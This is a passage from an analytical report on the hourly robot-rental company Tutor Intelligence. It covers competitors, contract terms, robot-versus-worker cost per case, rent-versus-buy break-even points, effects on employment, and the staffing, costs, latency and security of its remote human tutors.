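Tutor was not the first company to charge for robots by the hour. Formic, an American company founded in 2020, began offering robots for "a low hourly rate and no upfront cost" in 2021, according to Gear Technology's *Robotics-as-a-Service Lets Manufacturers 'Hire' Robots at Low Hourly Rate* (2021). It bought robots from established makers such as Fanuc, arranged their installation, maintained them and did not charge for downtime. Co-founder Misa Ilkhechi described Formic to OEM Magazine in 2022 as a combination of a financing, service and robotics company.

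Formic also dealt with the problem of slow work. Its founders told AgriTechTomorrow (2021) that they quoted an hourly rate together with clear output requirements for the system. Customers could therefore compare robots by output as well as hourly price. Tutor may well agree on similar targets privately, but it does not advertise any.

Paying by the hour could still mean keeping the robots for years. GreenSeed, a packing company in Illinois, took two Formic palletizers in early 2022. Griffen reports in *GreenSeed Contract Packaging Increases Line Efficiency Through Automation* that GreenSeed paid nothing until the robots met the agreed performance, and after that paid only for the hours it used them. But the robots were to stay for five years, and Griffen does not say whether GreenSeed could have sent them back early. Formic would have had reason to want a term that long, since it had designed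 the installation around GreenSeed's floor and would have had to pay for that work again elsewhere.

In December 2022 Formic introduced a plan called Flex that let customers exchange robots at no cost when their needs changed (Robotics & Automation News, 2022). Formic's website now says customers can swap equipment without renegotiating their "monthly agreement". The phrase suggests a move toward subscriptions, although a monthly agreement could still charge by the hour. If Formic has made that move, it is probably because a fixed fee gives the owner of an expensive machine a steadier income.

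Formic is still in business and growing. It raised $50 million in October 2026 (Dina, *Formic raises $50M to move factory robots beyond single tasks*, 2026). It plans to expand from single-task robots to general-purpose ones, which makes it a more direct rival to Tutor (Evertiq, *US startup Formic raises $50 million to scale Physical AI*, 2026). Formic's record is encouraging for Tutor because it shows that a robot-rental company can last for years and keep attracting investors. It does not show that hourly rental with no commitment is profitable, because Formic placed at least some of its robots for long periods and may have changed how it charges.

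### Hidden catches and continuing dependence

"Robotics as a service often has hidden catches," Gruenstein told Demaitre, "so we talk in terms of usage-based pricing." He did not name any, but ordinary robot contracts contain some likely ones. At RobotLAB, a large American robot integrator, a subscription starts on the day the robot is deployed and runs for a fixed term. Bear Robotics' *Customer Agreement Terms & Conditions* let the customer use the robots only at an authorized site and for an authorized purpose. Under similar terms, a plant would need permission to lend a robot to its sister plant for a busy week.

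These clauses are reasonable from the supplier's side and not very hidden, but "as a service" sounds flexible even when the contract commits the customer for years. Tutor's month-to-month terms avoid this problem because a customer can treat every month as a trial. By contrast, Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the logistics company GXO has agreed a RaaS plan with the robot maker Apptronik for up to 1,000 robots over four years, but only if trials succeed.

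But usage-based pricing can have catches, such as a minimum bill or a broad definition of an hour. The customer also pays for things the hourly price doesn't cover, including the electrical supply and compressed air that BetterBody Foods had to install. And Tutor has not really abandoned the term "Robots as a Service", which its home page used to describe the business model at the start of 2026.

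The payment terms do win customers. Y International, a New Jersey company that exports groceries and household goods, handles about 5,000 SKUs every 45 days and had been looking at automation since before the pandemic. Other suppliers wanted it to buy a robot before finding out whether the robot worked. Its regional manager, Scott Weber, was afraid of paying "out the nose" for robots that could not do the job, and said Tutor's pricing was "what sold it". Tutor supplied the article, Packaging World's *AI-Based RaaS Packaging Handles CPG Exporter's High-Changeover*, so Weber's praise is advertising, but his reason for hesitating is believable.

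In the same article, the operations manager, Justin Altman, says that Tutor answers the phone immediately when something looks wrong, can see the problem and usually fixes it at once. This quick service also means that Y International relies on people at another company, with a live view of its warehouse, to keep its lines moving. TrustList points out that a customer depends on Tutor's staff and software for as long as the robots stay, and advises putting response times and access to the robots' data into the service agreement.

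A customer who bought the robot with a service plan would still depend on Tutor for model updates, and probably for remote tutors whenever the robot encountered something new. A conventional palletizer with fixed waypoints would keep stacking the same boxes without its maker's support, and any competent integrator could repair it. How much Cassie could do if Tutor closed or dropped the model is not publicly known, and a buyer should find out before paying for one.

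A customer can leave at the end of a month, but unless the contract says otherwise, Tutor may also be able to raise the price or withdraw the robot at equally short notice. It might do so to send the robot to a customer who pays $18 instead of $14. A plant that has given up its palletizing crew would then have a few weeks to hire another. The plant could protect itself by negotiating a limit on price increases and a longer notice period for Tutor than for itself, and by keeping a few workers who know how to stack a pallet.

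## A robot's hour against a worker's hour

Tutor charges $14 to $18 an hour for a robot, which is less than most American employers pay for a person who moves boxes by hand. Whether the robot is actually cheaper depends on how many cases each moves in an hour and how much help the robot needs.

### What a worker costs

The median hand packer earned $36,280 a year in May 2025 and the median hand laborer or material mover $40,240, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hand Laborers and Material Movers*. Over a standard year of 2,080 hours, that comes to $17.44 and $19.35 an hour. Cassie mostly does the work of a laborer, who moves boxes, and Sonny would mostly do the work of a packer, who fills them. Pay is higher in the industries where Tutor's robots work. The bureau's broader group of manual movers, which also includes shelf stockers and refuse collectors, earned a median of about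 $19.90 an hour in manufacturing and $21.50 in transportation and warehousing.

Employers also pay for benefits, which include paid leave, overtime premiums, insurance, pensions and payroll taxes. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), private employers spent an average of $24.66 an hour on wages for transportation and material moving jobs in March 2026, and benefits added $11.15, or 45 percent. But that group includes truck drivers and airline pilots, who tend to have better benefits than packers. For the same group in retail, wages average $18.27 and benefits add 35 percent. For private-sector workers near the bottom of the pay scale, at about $15 an hour, benefits add only 21 percent.

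| Occupation | Median wage | Cost with 21% benefits | With 35% | With 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand packer | $17.44 | $21.10 | $23.54 | $25.29 |
| Hand laborer or material mover | $19.35 | $23.41 | $26.12 | $28.06 |

These totals don't count overtime twice, because the wage survey excludes overtime and shift differentials (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026). The totals are slightly out of date. Private employers' compensation costs rose 3.4 percent in the year to September 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Employment Cost Index*, 2026), so current totals are probably about 5 percent higher.

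If a typical laborer costs $26 an hour, a robot at $14 an hour is 46 percent cheaper, and one at $18 is 31 percent cheaper. BetterBody Foods' reported saving of 36 percent falls between the two. At Tutor's prices, that saving implies a worker who costs $22 to $28 an hour, close to the range in the table. Pulley may therefore have simply compared the robot's hourly price with the worker's hourly cost.

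The gap closes where wages are low. A tenth of hand packers earn $13.41 an hour or less, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 53-7064.00*. Adding 21 percent for benefits brings the cost of a worker at that wage to about $16 an hour, which is between the lowest and highest hourly costs of a robot.

### Cost per case

A plant needs cases moved, so the cost per case matters more than the hourly rate. At $14 an hour, Cassie costs 1.7 cents per case at its top speed and 3.9 cents at 6 cases a minute.

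How fast a person can stack boxes depends mainly on how heavy the boxes are. The lifting equation of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government research agency, gives some idea of a sustainable pace. It sets a limit of 51 pounds for an occasional lift in ideal conditions and lowers it as lifts become more frequent. For a worker who lifts six times a minute all day, the limit is multiplied by 0.27, which brings it to just under 14 pounds. The limit is advisory and many workers exceed it, but it suggests that 6 boxes a minute is a fair assumption for light boxes over a full shift and a punishing pace for heavy ones. At that pace, a worker who costs $26 an hour moves each box for 7.2 cents.

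| Cases per minute | Cases per hour | Robot at $14 | Robot at $18 | Worker at $26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 840 | 1.7¢ | 2.1¢ | 3.1¢ |
| 10 | 600 | 2.3¢ | 3.0¢ | 4.3¢ |
| 6 | 360 | 3.9¢ | 5.0¢ | 7.2¢ |
| 3 | 180 | 7.8¢ | 10.0¢ | 14.4¢ |

A buyer can also compare the two without knowing either speed exactly. A robot at $14 an hour costs less per case than a worker at $26 an hour if it works at more than 54 percent of the worker's pace. At $18 an hour, the threshold is 69 percent. Cassie should easily exceed that if its normal speed is anywhere near its advertised one.

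Sonny has a harder task, because packers are paid less than laborers and are quick with small items. A packer costs $23.54 an hour, so a robot at $14 an hour has to work at 59 percent of the packer's speed to match the cost per item. At a third of a packer's speed, the fast end of Epoch AI's range for robots, Sonny would take three hours and cost $42 to do what the packer does in one hour, so each item would cost almost 80 percent more.

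The 1.7 cents is a best case even for Cassie. On a line that turns out 6 cases a minute, a robot and a person both move 6, so the saving comes entirely from the difference in hourly price. Cassie's full speed matters more in depalletizing, where the boxes are already waiting, or on a very fast line.

### The staff time a robot still needs

Somebody on site still has to remove shrink wrap, replace broken pallets, pick up fallen boxes and call Tutor when the robot stops and nobody there has noticed. The robot's cost per case is therefore its hourly price plus the cost of this staff time, divided by the number of cases it handles in an hour. If a worker who costs $26 an hour spends 6 minutes of every hour on a $14 robot, the robot's hourly cost rises to $16.60, and at 15 minutes it rises to $20.50. At about 28 minutes, the robot costs as much as a person who works at the same speed. An $18 robot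 reaches that point at about 18 minutes.

New products add a fixed cost. At Productiv, programming a new SKU takes a day. If that means eight hours of a $26-an-hour employee's time, it costs $208. That adds 0.2 cents a case over a run of 100,000 cases, but 4.2 cents over a run of 5,000, which is more than it costs to have Cassie move the case at full speed. The programmer may well earn more than $26 an hour, or may work for Tutor, so that the customer doesn't pay directly. Either way, a plant with long runs is much cheaper to serve.

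Saving hours of work doesn't always save money. If an employee spends half the day stacking pallets and the other half taping boxes and sweeping, a robot can take over the stacking, but the plant still pays the full salary and benefits only if it has other work for the employee. Savings are simplest at plants that have a person palletizing on every shift, or that can't fill the job and are paying overtime to cover it.

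Tutor's founders understand this arithmetic. Kosowsky-Sachs told Manufacturing Dive that a company can build the world's most capable robot and still be "uninvestable" if the return on it isn't extremely competitive.

### Renting against buying

The $150,000 that Productiv did not want to spend would pay for 5.4 years of single-shift work at $14 an hour, or 4.2 years at $18. Over five years, buying looks cheaper than renting at $14 an hour for any plant that uses the robot more than about 2,100 hours a year.

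That sum leaves out maintenance, financing and resale value, and perhaps integration, the work of connecting the machine to the rest of the line. Suppose the plant borrows the whole $150,000 at 8 percent, repays it over five years, spends $15,000 a year on maintenance and software, and sells the machine for $30,000 at the end. The loan payments are about $37,600 a year. Adding maintenance and software, and subtracting about $5,100 a year for the resale after allowing for interest, brings the total cost to roughly $47,500 a year.

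| Use | Hours a year | Cost per hour if bought | Cheaper at Tutor's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shift | 2,000 | $23.70 | Renting |
| Two shifts | 4,000 | $11.90 | Buying |
| Three shifts | 6,000 | $7.90 | Buying |

On these assumptions, the break-even point against a $14 hourly rental rises from 2,100 hours a year to 3,400, a little under two full shifts. Against an $18 rental, it is about 2,600 hours. If Productiv's $150,000 did not include integration and that cost another $50,000, the break-even point at $14 would rise to about 4,300 hours. Maintenance would in fact cost more on a machine that runs day and night, which slightly favors renting. Taxes favor buying, since US law now lets a profitable company deduct the full price of most new equipment in the first year.

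Resale value matters most when plans change. A contract packer that loses a client after one year of single-shift work has spent $28,000 on a rented robot. If it had bought the robot and could resell it for only half the price, it would have lost $75,000 plus upkeep. A conventional machine built around one product might sell for less than half its price.

The comparison also holds only if the two machines do the same job. A conventional palletizer that moves twice as many cases an hour would halve the cost per case for a plant that can keep it busy. But if it can't handle half of the plant's boxes, people would still have to stack those. Productiv has so many different kits that this limitation was probably at least as important as the price.

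### Is this kind of labor scarce?

Tutor told Demaitre that its price was competitive with "increasingly scarce" manual labor. If manual workers were becoming scarcer, employers would be raising their pay faster than other workers' pay and leaving more manual jobs unfilled.

Pay growth supports the claim over the longer run. The median hand packer's wage rose 40 percent between May 2019 and May 2025, compared with 24.5 percent for the median occupation, according to WageDex, a website that compiles Bureau of Labor Statistics data. Higher state minimum wages explain some of this, but employers were clearly competing for packers after the pandemic. Recent pay growth looks more ordinary. The bureau's *Employment Cost Index* (2026) shows that total compensation in transportation and material moving jobs rose 3.4 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. That matches the rate for the whole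 private sector in the year to September, when average wages fell slightly after inflation.

Vacancy figures don't appear to show a worsening shortage of people to stack boxes, though they are volatile and group warehouses with airlines, railways and power companies. In October 2025, the sector's share of unfilled jobs was 1.4 percentage points higher than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job openings estimated rate and level changes*. A month later, the bureau reported, openings fell by 108,000, and in December layoffs in the sector rose by 103,000. Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that by October 2026 the national vacancy rate had reached its highest level since May 2024, but that finance and professional services led the increase.

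Hiring a worker takes about as long as getting a robot. Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics* (2025) counted 320,950 advertisements for hand laborers, packers and stockers from December 2024 to April 2025, excluding those from staffing firms. The median advertisement stayed up for 29 days, and Tutor promises to deliver a robot in 30.

Turnover is a better argument for the robots. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 904,200 openings a year for manual movers over the decade to 2035, equal to 13 percent of the 6.9 million jobs. Only about 3 percent of the openings come from growth, and the rest replace people who retire, leave work or change occupation. The projection doesn't count people who leave one warehouse for the same job at another, so turnover at a single site is higher. Each replacement needs a few days to a month of training. A manager who is always hiring will feel short of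 workers even when applicants are plentiful.

Injuries are one reason people leave. The bureau lists hand laborers among the occupations with the highest rates of injury and illness. Most of the injuries are sprains, strains and overexertion from heavy loads. Its injury survey for 2021 recorded 5.5 cases per 100 full-time workers in warehousing and storage, about twice the 2.7 for all private industry. Insurance hides much of the cost from employers. Workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work, costs private employers an average of only 42 cents an hour, though warehouses presumably pay more. So a robot that takes over the heaviest lifting is worth more to the workers, and to a manager trying to keep them, than the insurance bill suggests.

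### What robots do to jobs and pay

*Robots and Jobs* (2020), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is the usual benchmark for the effect of robots on American workers. They compared 722 commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. Some industries, above all car making, adopted many more robots than others, so an area's exposure depended on which industries it had at the start. Local troubles might also have led factories to automate, so Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each industry's adoption from the robots the same industry had installed in five European countries.

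In an area with one more robot per thousand workers than elsewhere, the share of people with jobs fell by about 0.4 percentage points and wages fell by about 0.8 percent. After accounting for other areas' gains from cheaper goods, the share of people with jobs nationally fell by 0.2 points, or roughly 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages fell by 0.42 percent. The main doubt is whether the method fully separates the effects of robots from those of the car industry's other problems in those years, although the estimates held up after controlling for Chinese imports and offshoring.

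In *Robots and Firms* (2021), Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Those that adopted robots increased their output by 20 to 25 percent within four years and employed about 10 percent more people, while firms without robots lost jobs. A firm that cuts its costs can take business from its competitors, whose workers may then lose their jobs. A plant manager may therefore be right that nobody was laid off after the robots came, even if jobs were lost elsewhere in the industry.

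The recent evidence from warehouses comes mainly from Amazon, the largest user of warehouse robots. In October 2025, Karen Weise reported in the New York Times that, according to internal documents, Amazon's robotics team expected automation to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 Americans by 2027. A new warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, with about a thousand robots, needed a quarter fewer workers than it would have without them. Amazon replied that the documents reflected one team's view, not its overall hiring plan. These are company forecasts, not measured effects, but they suggest that automation would cut jobs mostly by reducing hiring. Because warehouse turnover is high, a company can shrink its workforce quickly without layoffs.

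Robots also change the jobs that remain. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2025), Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Those with robots had about 40 percent fewer severe injuries but 77 percent more minor ones, probably because the robots spare people long walks and heavy loads but bring them shelf after shelf of goods, so they repeat the same movements faster. Cassie takes boxes away from people, so it should reduce their walking and lifting more than it speeds up their work. A packer upstream might still have to work faster to keep it supplied.

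Neither BetterBody Foods nor Productiv has said publicly what happened to the workers who used to stack their pallets. Tutor is too small to affect the national employment figures. If each robot eliminated 3.3 jobs, its planned 1,000 robots would eliminate 3,300, less than 0.1 percent of the 3.5 million jobs for hand laborers and packers. The bureau, whose projections allow for all kinds of automation, expects jobs for hand packers to fall 5 percent by 2035 and those for hand laborers to grow 2 percent.

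The direct loss of work found in the older studies should carry over to robots hired by the hour, since a palletizer does the same job whoever owns it. The offsetting gains may be smaller. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines "so-so" technologies when they are just cheap enough to replace people but save too little to lower prices much or create demand elsewhere. A Cassie fits that description if it rents for $18 an hour and needs 15 minutes of a worker's help each hour, because it then costs $24.50 an hour, against $26 for a worker. At $14 an hour and full speed, it would save too much to fit.

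Renting a robot by the hour differs from buying one mainly in timing. A factory that buys a robot commits itself for years, and the study of commuting zones measured changes over long periods. A factory that rents can add a robot for the Christmas rush and return it in January, so the first people to lose work would probably be temporary staff and employees who count on overtime. Annual employment figures would barely change if a factory rented a robot instead of hiring someone for six weeks.

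A plant that owns its robot has already paid for it, so in a downturn it will save money by cutting staff. A rented robot costs $14 to $18 for every hour it works, so the plant can also save money by returning it, particularly if it is slow or needs a lot of help. But if the robot costs less per case than the worker, the plant still saves more by letting the worker go.

Rented robots could put pressure on pay even in plants that don't use them. A manager who can get a palletizer within a month, with no capital budget, has a stronger bargaining position when workers on the pallet line ask for a raise. This effect would require far more robots than Tutor can now build, and no study has yet measured it for robots rented by the hour.

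## The remote human tutors

Tutor charges $14 to $18 an hour for a robot and pays its remote tutors out of that fee, so their help affects its profit much more than its customers' bills.

### When a robot gets stuck

If Cassie tries to lift a case with a torn lid, the gripper can't seal against the tear, and a pressure sensor can register that the grip has failed. Some robots detect trouble before they move. *Robots "Over There"*, by the warehouse picking supplier Plus One Robotics, describes giving a robot a measure of confidence in its own abilities. For example, the software might score each possible grip and call a person if the best score is too low. If engineers set the threshold too high, the robot calls for help unnecessarily, and if they set it too low, it drops boxes. *Enhancing Robotic Unstructured Bin-Picking Performance by Enabling Remote Human Interventions*, by Kaipa, Kankanhalli-Nagendra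 and colleagues, presents a robot that calls a remote operator when it has difficulty making out the objects in a bin.

Tutor has not published how Cassie makes this decision. Gruenstein told Automated Warehouse only that a robot "enters an error situation" when it has to do something it has not done before, and that tutors on call then free it.

The tutors' interface has changed over time. In December 2025, operators in Watertown instructed robots in the field through a web portal, according to Tutor Intelligence's job advertisement *Robot Operator* (2025). In May 2026, the company was hiring software engineers to build displays that show a robot's surroundings in real time. By September, it wanted operators who could control robots with a virtual reality headset and handheld controllers, according to Tutor Intelligence's *VR Robot Operator and Support Technician* (2026). Tutor has not said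 whether the headset is for Cassie, Sonny or both.

The tutor can help by giving a hint or by steering the arm. To give a hint, the tutor might mark the edges of a box on the screen and leave the robot to work out the movement. The New York company SparkAI sold this kind of help for other firms' robots. According to Contreras, a stuck robot contacted SparkAI's software, which notified a specialist, who worked out a solution and sent back instructions. To steer, the tutor moves the arm directly. USV says Tutor's remote tutor "takes control for a moment", which sounds like steering, while "instructing" a robot through a web portal sounds more like hints. Tutor may well use both, since a hint is enough when the robot mistakes a taped seam for a gap, but not when a case is wedged against its neighbor.

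Tutor has not described how the robot resumes control. In a typical system, the tutor releases control, the robot takes new camera images, and the policy continues from there. The robot doesn't have to return to the exact point where it stopped, as one with fixed waypoints might. If a box has fallen out of reach, the tutor has to call someone on site. The episode also becomes training data, which is most useful if it includes the images, the tutor's commands and the result.

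### Helping customers and training robots

Remote tutors do three kinds of work. In full teleoperation, a tutor controls the robot the whole time. In an intervention, a tutor corrects or takes over from a robot that is otherwise working by itself. In labeling, a tutor reviews recordings afterwards and marks details such as whether a pick succeeded, which helps future models but not the robot that made the pick.

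| Work | At customers' sites | In Data Factory 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full teleoperation | The first pilot robot, in 2022 or 2023; not documented for Cassie | Yes, to demonstrate tasks |
| Intervention | Yes, on request | Yes, remote workers monitor and correct the robots |
| Labeling afterwards | Yes | Yes, people judge the robots' attempts |

Gruenstein described interventions on request in December 2025, when Cassie was the only robot Tutor was selling, so he almost certainly meant Cassie. SiliconANGLE reported the same month that tutors label data from production. The evidence about Data Factory 1 is from spring 2026 and concerns Sonny in training.

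The two groups of tutors are easy to confuse. Demaitre counted 45 to 50 tutors in Mexico and the Philippines supervising the 100 robots in Data Factory 1. That is about two robots per tutor if all the tutors work at once, or about six if they are spread over three shifts. Neither ratio applies to Cassie, because the robots in Data Factory 1 are in training, where they are supposed to fail often and people need to watch them fail.

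The same person may also do both jobs. Another Tutor Intelligence advertisement, for a *Robot Video Game Tester*, described a role that combined supporting robots in the field with generating data for machine learning. Even a full count of Tutor's operators would therefore not show how much of their time goes to paying customers.

### Measuring autonomy

Gruenstein called the first pilot robot "0% autonomous," which is clear enough, but "90 percent autonomous" could mean that a robot handles 90 percent of cases without help or that it works alone 90 percent of the time. It is more useful to know how often a robot needs help, measured in interventions per robot-hour, and how many robots there are per tutor on duty, which determines what the help costs.

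The length of each intervention connects the measures. A robot that needs 30 seconds of help six times an hour takes up three minutes of a tutor's time per hour, so one tutor could serve at most 20 such robots. If Cassie moves 14 cases a minute, six requests an hour means one for every 140 cases, so the robot handles 99.3 percent of cases alone but still needs help every ten minutes.

Tutor publishes neither measure. It presumably tracks uptime, the average time between failures and the average time to repair internally, since it asks for experience with them in its advertisement for a fleet reliability manager.

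A low intervention rate can also be misleading. A robot could drop one box in fifty and still have a perfect rate if it never requested help. The rate also falls if Tutor accepts only easy jobs, and rises when it takes on a customer with difficult boxes. An investor should ask for the rate at the same sites over time and the number of dropped or misplaced boxes.

### What remote help costs

The following figures are illustrative, because Tutor's own are not public. If 100 robots each ask for help 6 times an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, they need 18,000 seconds, or 5 hours, of tutors' time every hour. That would require more than five tutors, because requests come at random. Several robots sometimes get stuck at once, and five tutors would have no spare time to clear the backlog.

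The waits are estimated with Erlang C, a standard formula for staffing call centers. It assumes that requests arrive independently and that some take much longer than others. The costs are based on an assumed rate of $6 for each hour a tutor is on duty.

| Tutors on duty for 100 robots | Requests that have to wait | Average wait | Cost per robot-hour | Share of a $14 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
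| 5 | Nearly all | Long | $0.30 | 2.1% |
| 6 | 59% | 18 seconds | $0.36 | 2.6% |
| 7 | 32% | 5 seconds | $0.42 | 3.0% |
| 8 | 17% | 2 seconds | $0.48 | 3.4% |

Going from six tutors to eight costs 12 cents per robot-hour and almost eliminates the wait. At $6 an hour, making robots queue to save money would be foolish. Real requests would probably come in bunches, for example when several plants start their morning shifts, so Tutor would need a few more people than the formula gives.

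Small fleets need more tutors per robot. Ten robots with the same rate of requests together need only 30 minutes of a tutor's time per hour, but with one tutor on duty the average wait is 30 seconds. A second tutor cuts the wait to 2 seconds but leaves only five robots per tutor, compared with more than twelve in the larger fleet, whose robots are no better.

The cost also depends heavily on where the tutors live. Tutor Intelligence's *Robot Video Game Operator* listing advertised $20 to $23 an hour for operators in Watertown. Adding 30 percent for benefits to the midpoint brings the cost to about $28 an hour.

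| Robots per tutor on duty | Share of a $14 price at $6 per tutor-hour | At $28 per tutor-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 200% |
| 5 | 9% | 40% |
| 10 | 4% | 20% |
| 20 | 2% | 10% |

Tutor would lose money on any robot that needed the full attention of a tutor in Watertown. If the tutor were abroad at $6 an hour, the company would have $8 an hour left for the machine, repairs, installation and all other costs. When each tutor handles ten robots, remote help is a minor cost abroad but still a substantial one in Massachusetts.

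Tutor also pays for hours when nothing goes wrong. In December 2025 its advertised shifts covered 24 hours a day, including weekends. Suppose it had 20 robots that each worked 40 hours a week on different shifts. At $14 an hour, they would bring in $11,200 a week, and keeping one Watertown tutor on duty around the clock would cost $4,704, or 42 percent of that. The same coverage by a tutor paid $6 an hour would cost $1,008, or 9 percent. These percentages shrink as the fleet grows, even if the robots don't improve.

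### Remote help in other industries

Plus One Robotics calls its remote helpers crew chiefs, and they are available around the clock, according to Robotics 24/7's *How Supervised Autonomy Keeps Robot Arms Moving*. They respond in 2 to 5 seconds and can fix more than 98 percent of problems remotely, the company says in *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation*. It also calculates that 300,000 interventions in one warehouse would cost $15 million ($50 each) if on-site workers handled them, but $750,000 ($2.50 each) if remote staff did.

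The $50 would pay for nearly two hours of a typical laborer's time, so Plus One presumably included lost production. In the illustration above, a 30-second intervention by a tutor paid $6 an hour costs 5 cents, or about 8 cents with enough tutors to prevent queues. If Tutor's interventions cost $2.50 each, like Plus One's, six an hour would cost $15, which is more than Tutor's lowest hourly price for the robot and over half its highest. The 8 cents and the $2.50 probably cover different things, but an estimate based only on tutors' wages may leave out large costs for software, management and idle time.

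Driverless taxi companies have disclosed their ratios of remote assistants to cars. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, told CNBC in November 2023 that its cars called for remote help every four to five miles and that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The New York Times had reported that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers per car, most of whom were presumably not remote assistants. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

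The difference between Cruise and Waymo is in the direction Tutor needs, but it compares two companies at different times, and some of Waymo's cars are parked at any given time. Waymo's assistants also respond to requests from the car but don't drive it, which leaves most of the work to the car. A taxi may travel for miles on an open road without difficulty, while a palletizer has a new chance to fail every few seconds.

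The closest comparison may be with robots that restock drinks in Japanese convenience stores. Astro Robotics staff in Manila operate these Tokyo-made robots, which serve over 100 stores, according to Astro Robotics Services' *Robot Operator*. Michael Beltran reported in Rest of World in 2025 that each worker monitored about 50 robots, which needed human help about 4 percent of the time. Like Cassie, these robots pick up packaged goods, but they handle a narrow range of bottles and cans, and no production line depends on them. One tutor for 50 robots is therefore achievable in an easy job, but assuming the same ratio for Cassie would be optimistic.

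### Delay, lost connections and security

A signal in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a round trip between Manila and Chicago takes at least 130 milliseconds, and real connections are slower. An arm moving at 1 meter a second travels 13 centimeters in that time, or about 38 centimeters if the tutor also takes a quarter of a second to react. A tutor steering from the Philippines therefore has to move the arm slowly or in short steps. The delay from Mexico is shorter because it is much closer. Delay hardly matters when the tutor only gives a hint, because the robot carries out the movement itself.

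If the connection fails while a tutor is steering, the robot has to stop safely by itself. Phantom Auto, a company that employed remote forklift drivers, used a machine learning algorithm to stop the forklift safely when the connection lagged or failed, according to *No Hardhat Required*. An arm holding a case by suction must also keep the suction on when it stops, or it will drop the case.

All of Tutor's robots connect to Amazon's cloud service, Gruenstein told Manufacturing Dive. If the internet fails, Cassie can keep working without remote help if its policy runs on a computer inside the robot, but it stops if the policy runs in the cloud. Tutor has not said where the policy runs. The lidar zones that stop the arm when someone comes near should work without the internet in either case, and no tutor should be able to switch them off.

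Remote control also gives attackers a way in. In 2017, researchers from the security firm Trend Micro and the Politecnico di Milano showed that an attacker with network access to an industrial robot arm could secretly change its movements. Someone who stole a tutor's password might be able to move Cassie or watch the warehouse, and a break-in at Tutor's central systems could affect many customers at once. No attack on Tutor's robots is publicly known.

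The cameras raise a separate concern, because they can record employees' faces, shipping labels and unreleased products. This matters especially to contract packers such as Productiv, which handles other companies' goods and may have promised to keep them confidential. Before signing, a customer should ask:

- How long does the robot stay stopped, from the first error until it moves again, in 95 percent of cases? An average can hide the occasional ten-minute wait.
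- Can people on site free the robot when the internet is down?
- Who can watch the cameras, from which countries, and can they do so when the robot has not asked for help?
- How long does Tutor keep the footage, and does it go on training models with it after the contract ends?
- Does Tutor log every remote session, and can the customer see the log?

The first answer matters most on a line that can't be paused. If the line produces 6 cases a minute, a ten-minute wait leaves 60 cases piled up, and a person will have to come and move them.

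### Where the tutors work and what they earn

In June 2026, the Miami Herald article *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* reported that ten of the remote operators controlling the robots in Data Factory 1 were in Boston and the rest were in Mexico and the Philippines. Together with Demaitre's count, that suggests roughly one in six was in the United States. The advertisements describe a support team for customers' robots that works in person in Watertown. Tutor has not said whether its tutors abroad also help Cassie.

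The Watertown jobs pay more than the national median wage for the hand packers and laborers whose work the robots take over, though wages around Boston are higher than average. Tutor also offers operators health insurance that it pays for in full, at least 16 days of paid time off a year, and time and a half on federal holidays.

The work involves overnight shifts and a lot of repetition. Tutor wants its headset operators to keep a steady pace and minimize "hesitation, unnecessary movement, and repeated attempts", partly because the robots learn from their movements. The operators also troubleshoot faults and deal with customers. Fernando Flores, who guides robot arms at the training-data company Encord in California, can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. He told the Miami Herald that the repetition "can cause some discomfort", but that the job takes more thought than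 people assume.

Tutor has not published what its tutors in Mexico and the Philippines earn, or whether they are employees or contractors. Other companies' jobs give a rough idea. Keywords Studios' *ROBOT Pilot*, an advertisement for remote support of warehouse vehicles from Mexico City, offered 14,000 gross, presumably pesos a month, with medical insurance after 45 days. At 18 pesos to the dollar, that is a little over $4 an hour for full-time work. OnlineJobs.ph's *Robot Pilot* (2024) offered 8,000 Philippine pesos a month for driving delivery robots 20 hours a week, or about $1.60 an hour. Beltran reported similar pay at Astro Robotics, $250 to $315 a month.

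These examples suggest that a tutor-hour abroad could plausibly cost $6, including equipment, managers and perhaps a contractor's margin. But a tutor in Manila who covers an American day shift works at night, so Tutor Intelligence may have to pay more than the local rate to keep good people.

### Does remote work spread jobs or move them?

Remote operation can let people do work they otherwise couldn't. A person with a bad back can't stack 50-pound boxes but can guide a robot that does. In Mexico, researchers at Tecnológico de Monterrey are developing a system that would let people with motor disabilities operate factory robots remotely, TecScience reports. Their inspiration was a Tokyo café where people with severe disabilities serve customers through robots. For someone in a town with few employers, a remote job may also be better than any available locally, even at a wage that would be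 illegal in Massachusetts.

The opposing argument is that companies will use the same technology to avoid paying American wages. Ulrik Hansen, a co-founder of Encord, told the Miami Herald that his company would set up a teleoperation center in California, where hundreds of operators would learn where the robots fail. Once those patterns were clear, he said, Encord could move the work to cheaper places abroad or to the Midwest. Until recently, cleaning and packing had to be done by workers on site, but Gatsby, a San Francisco cleaning company, has already cleaned an American home with a robot controlled from Mexico.

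Which case is stronger depends mostly on the number of robots per tutor. If a tutor in Manila controls one robot in Ohio for the whole shift, a warehouse job has moved to Manila at a much lower wage. If eight tutors support 100 robots and each robot does one person's work, eight jobs have moved and machines have taken over the other 92. The workers in Ohio lose out in both situations unless they find other work, but the second creates far fewer jobs abroad. The tutors' jobs are also insecure, because every correction they make helps train the robots to need fewer.

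## How the robots' models are trained

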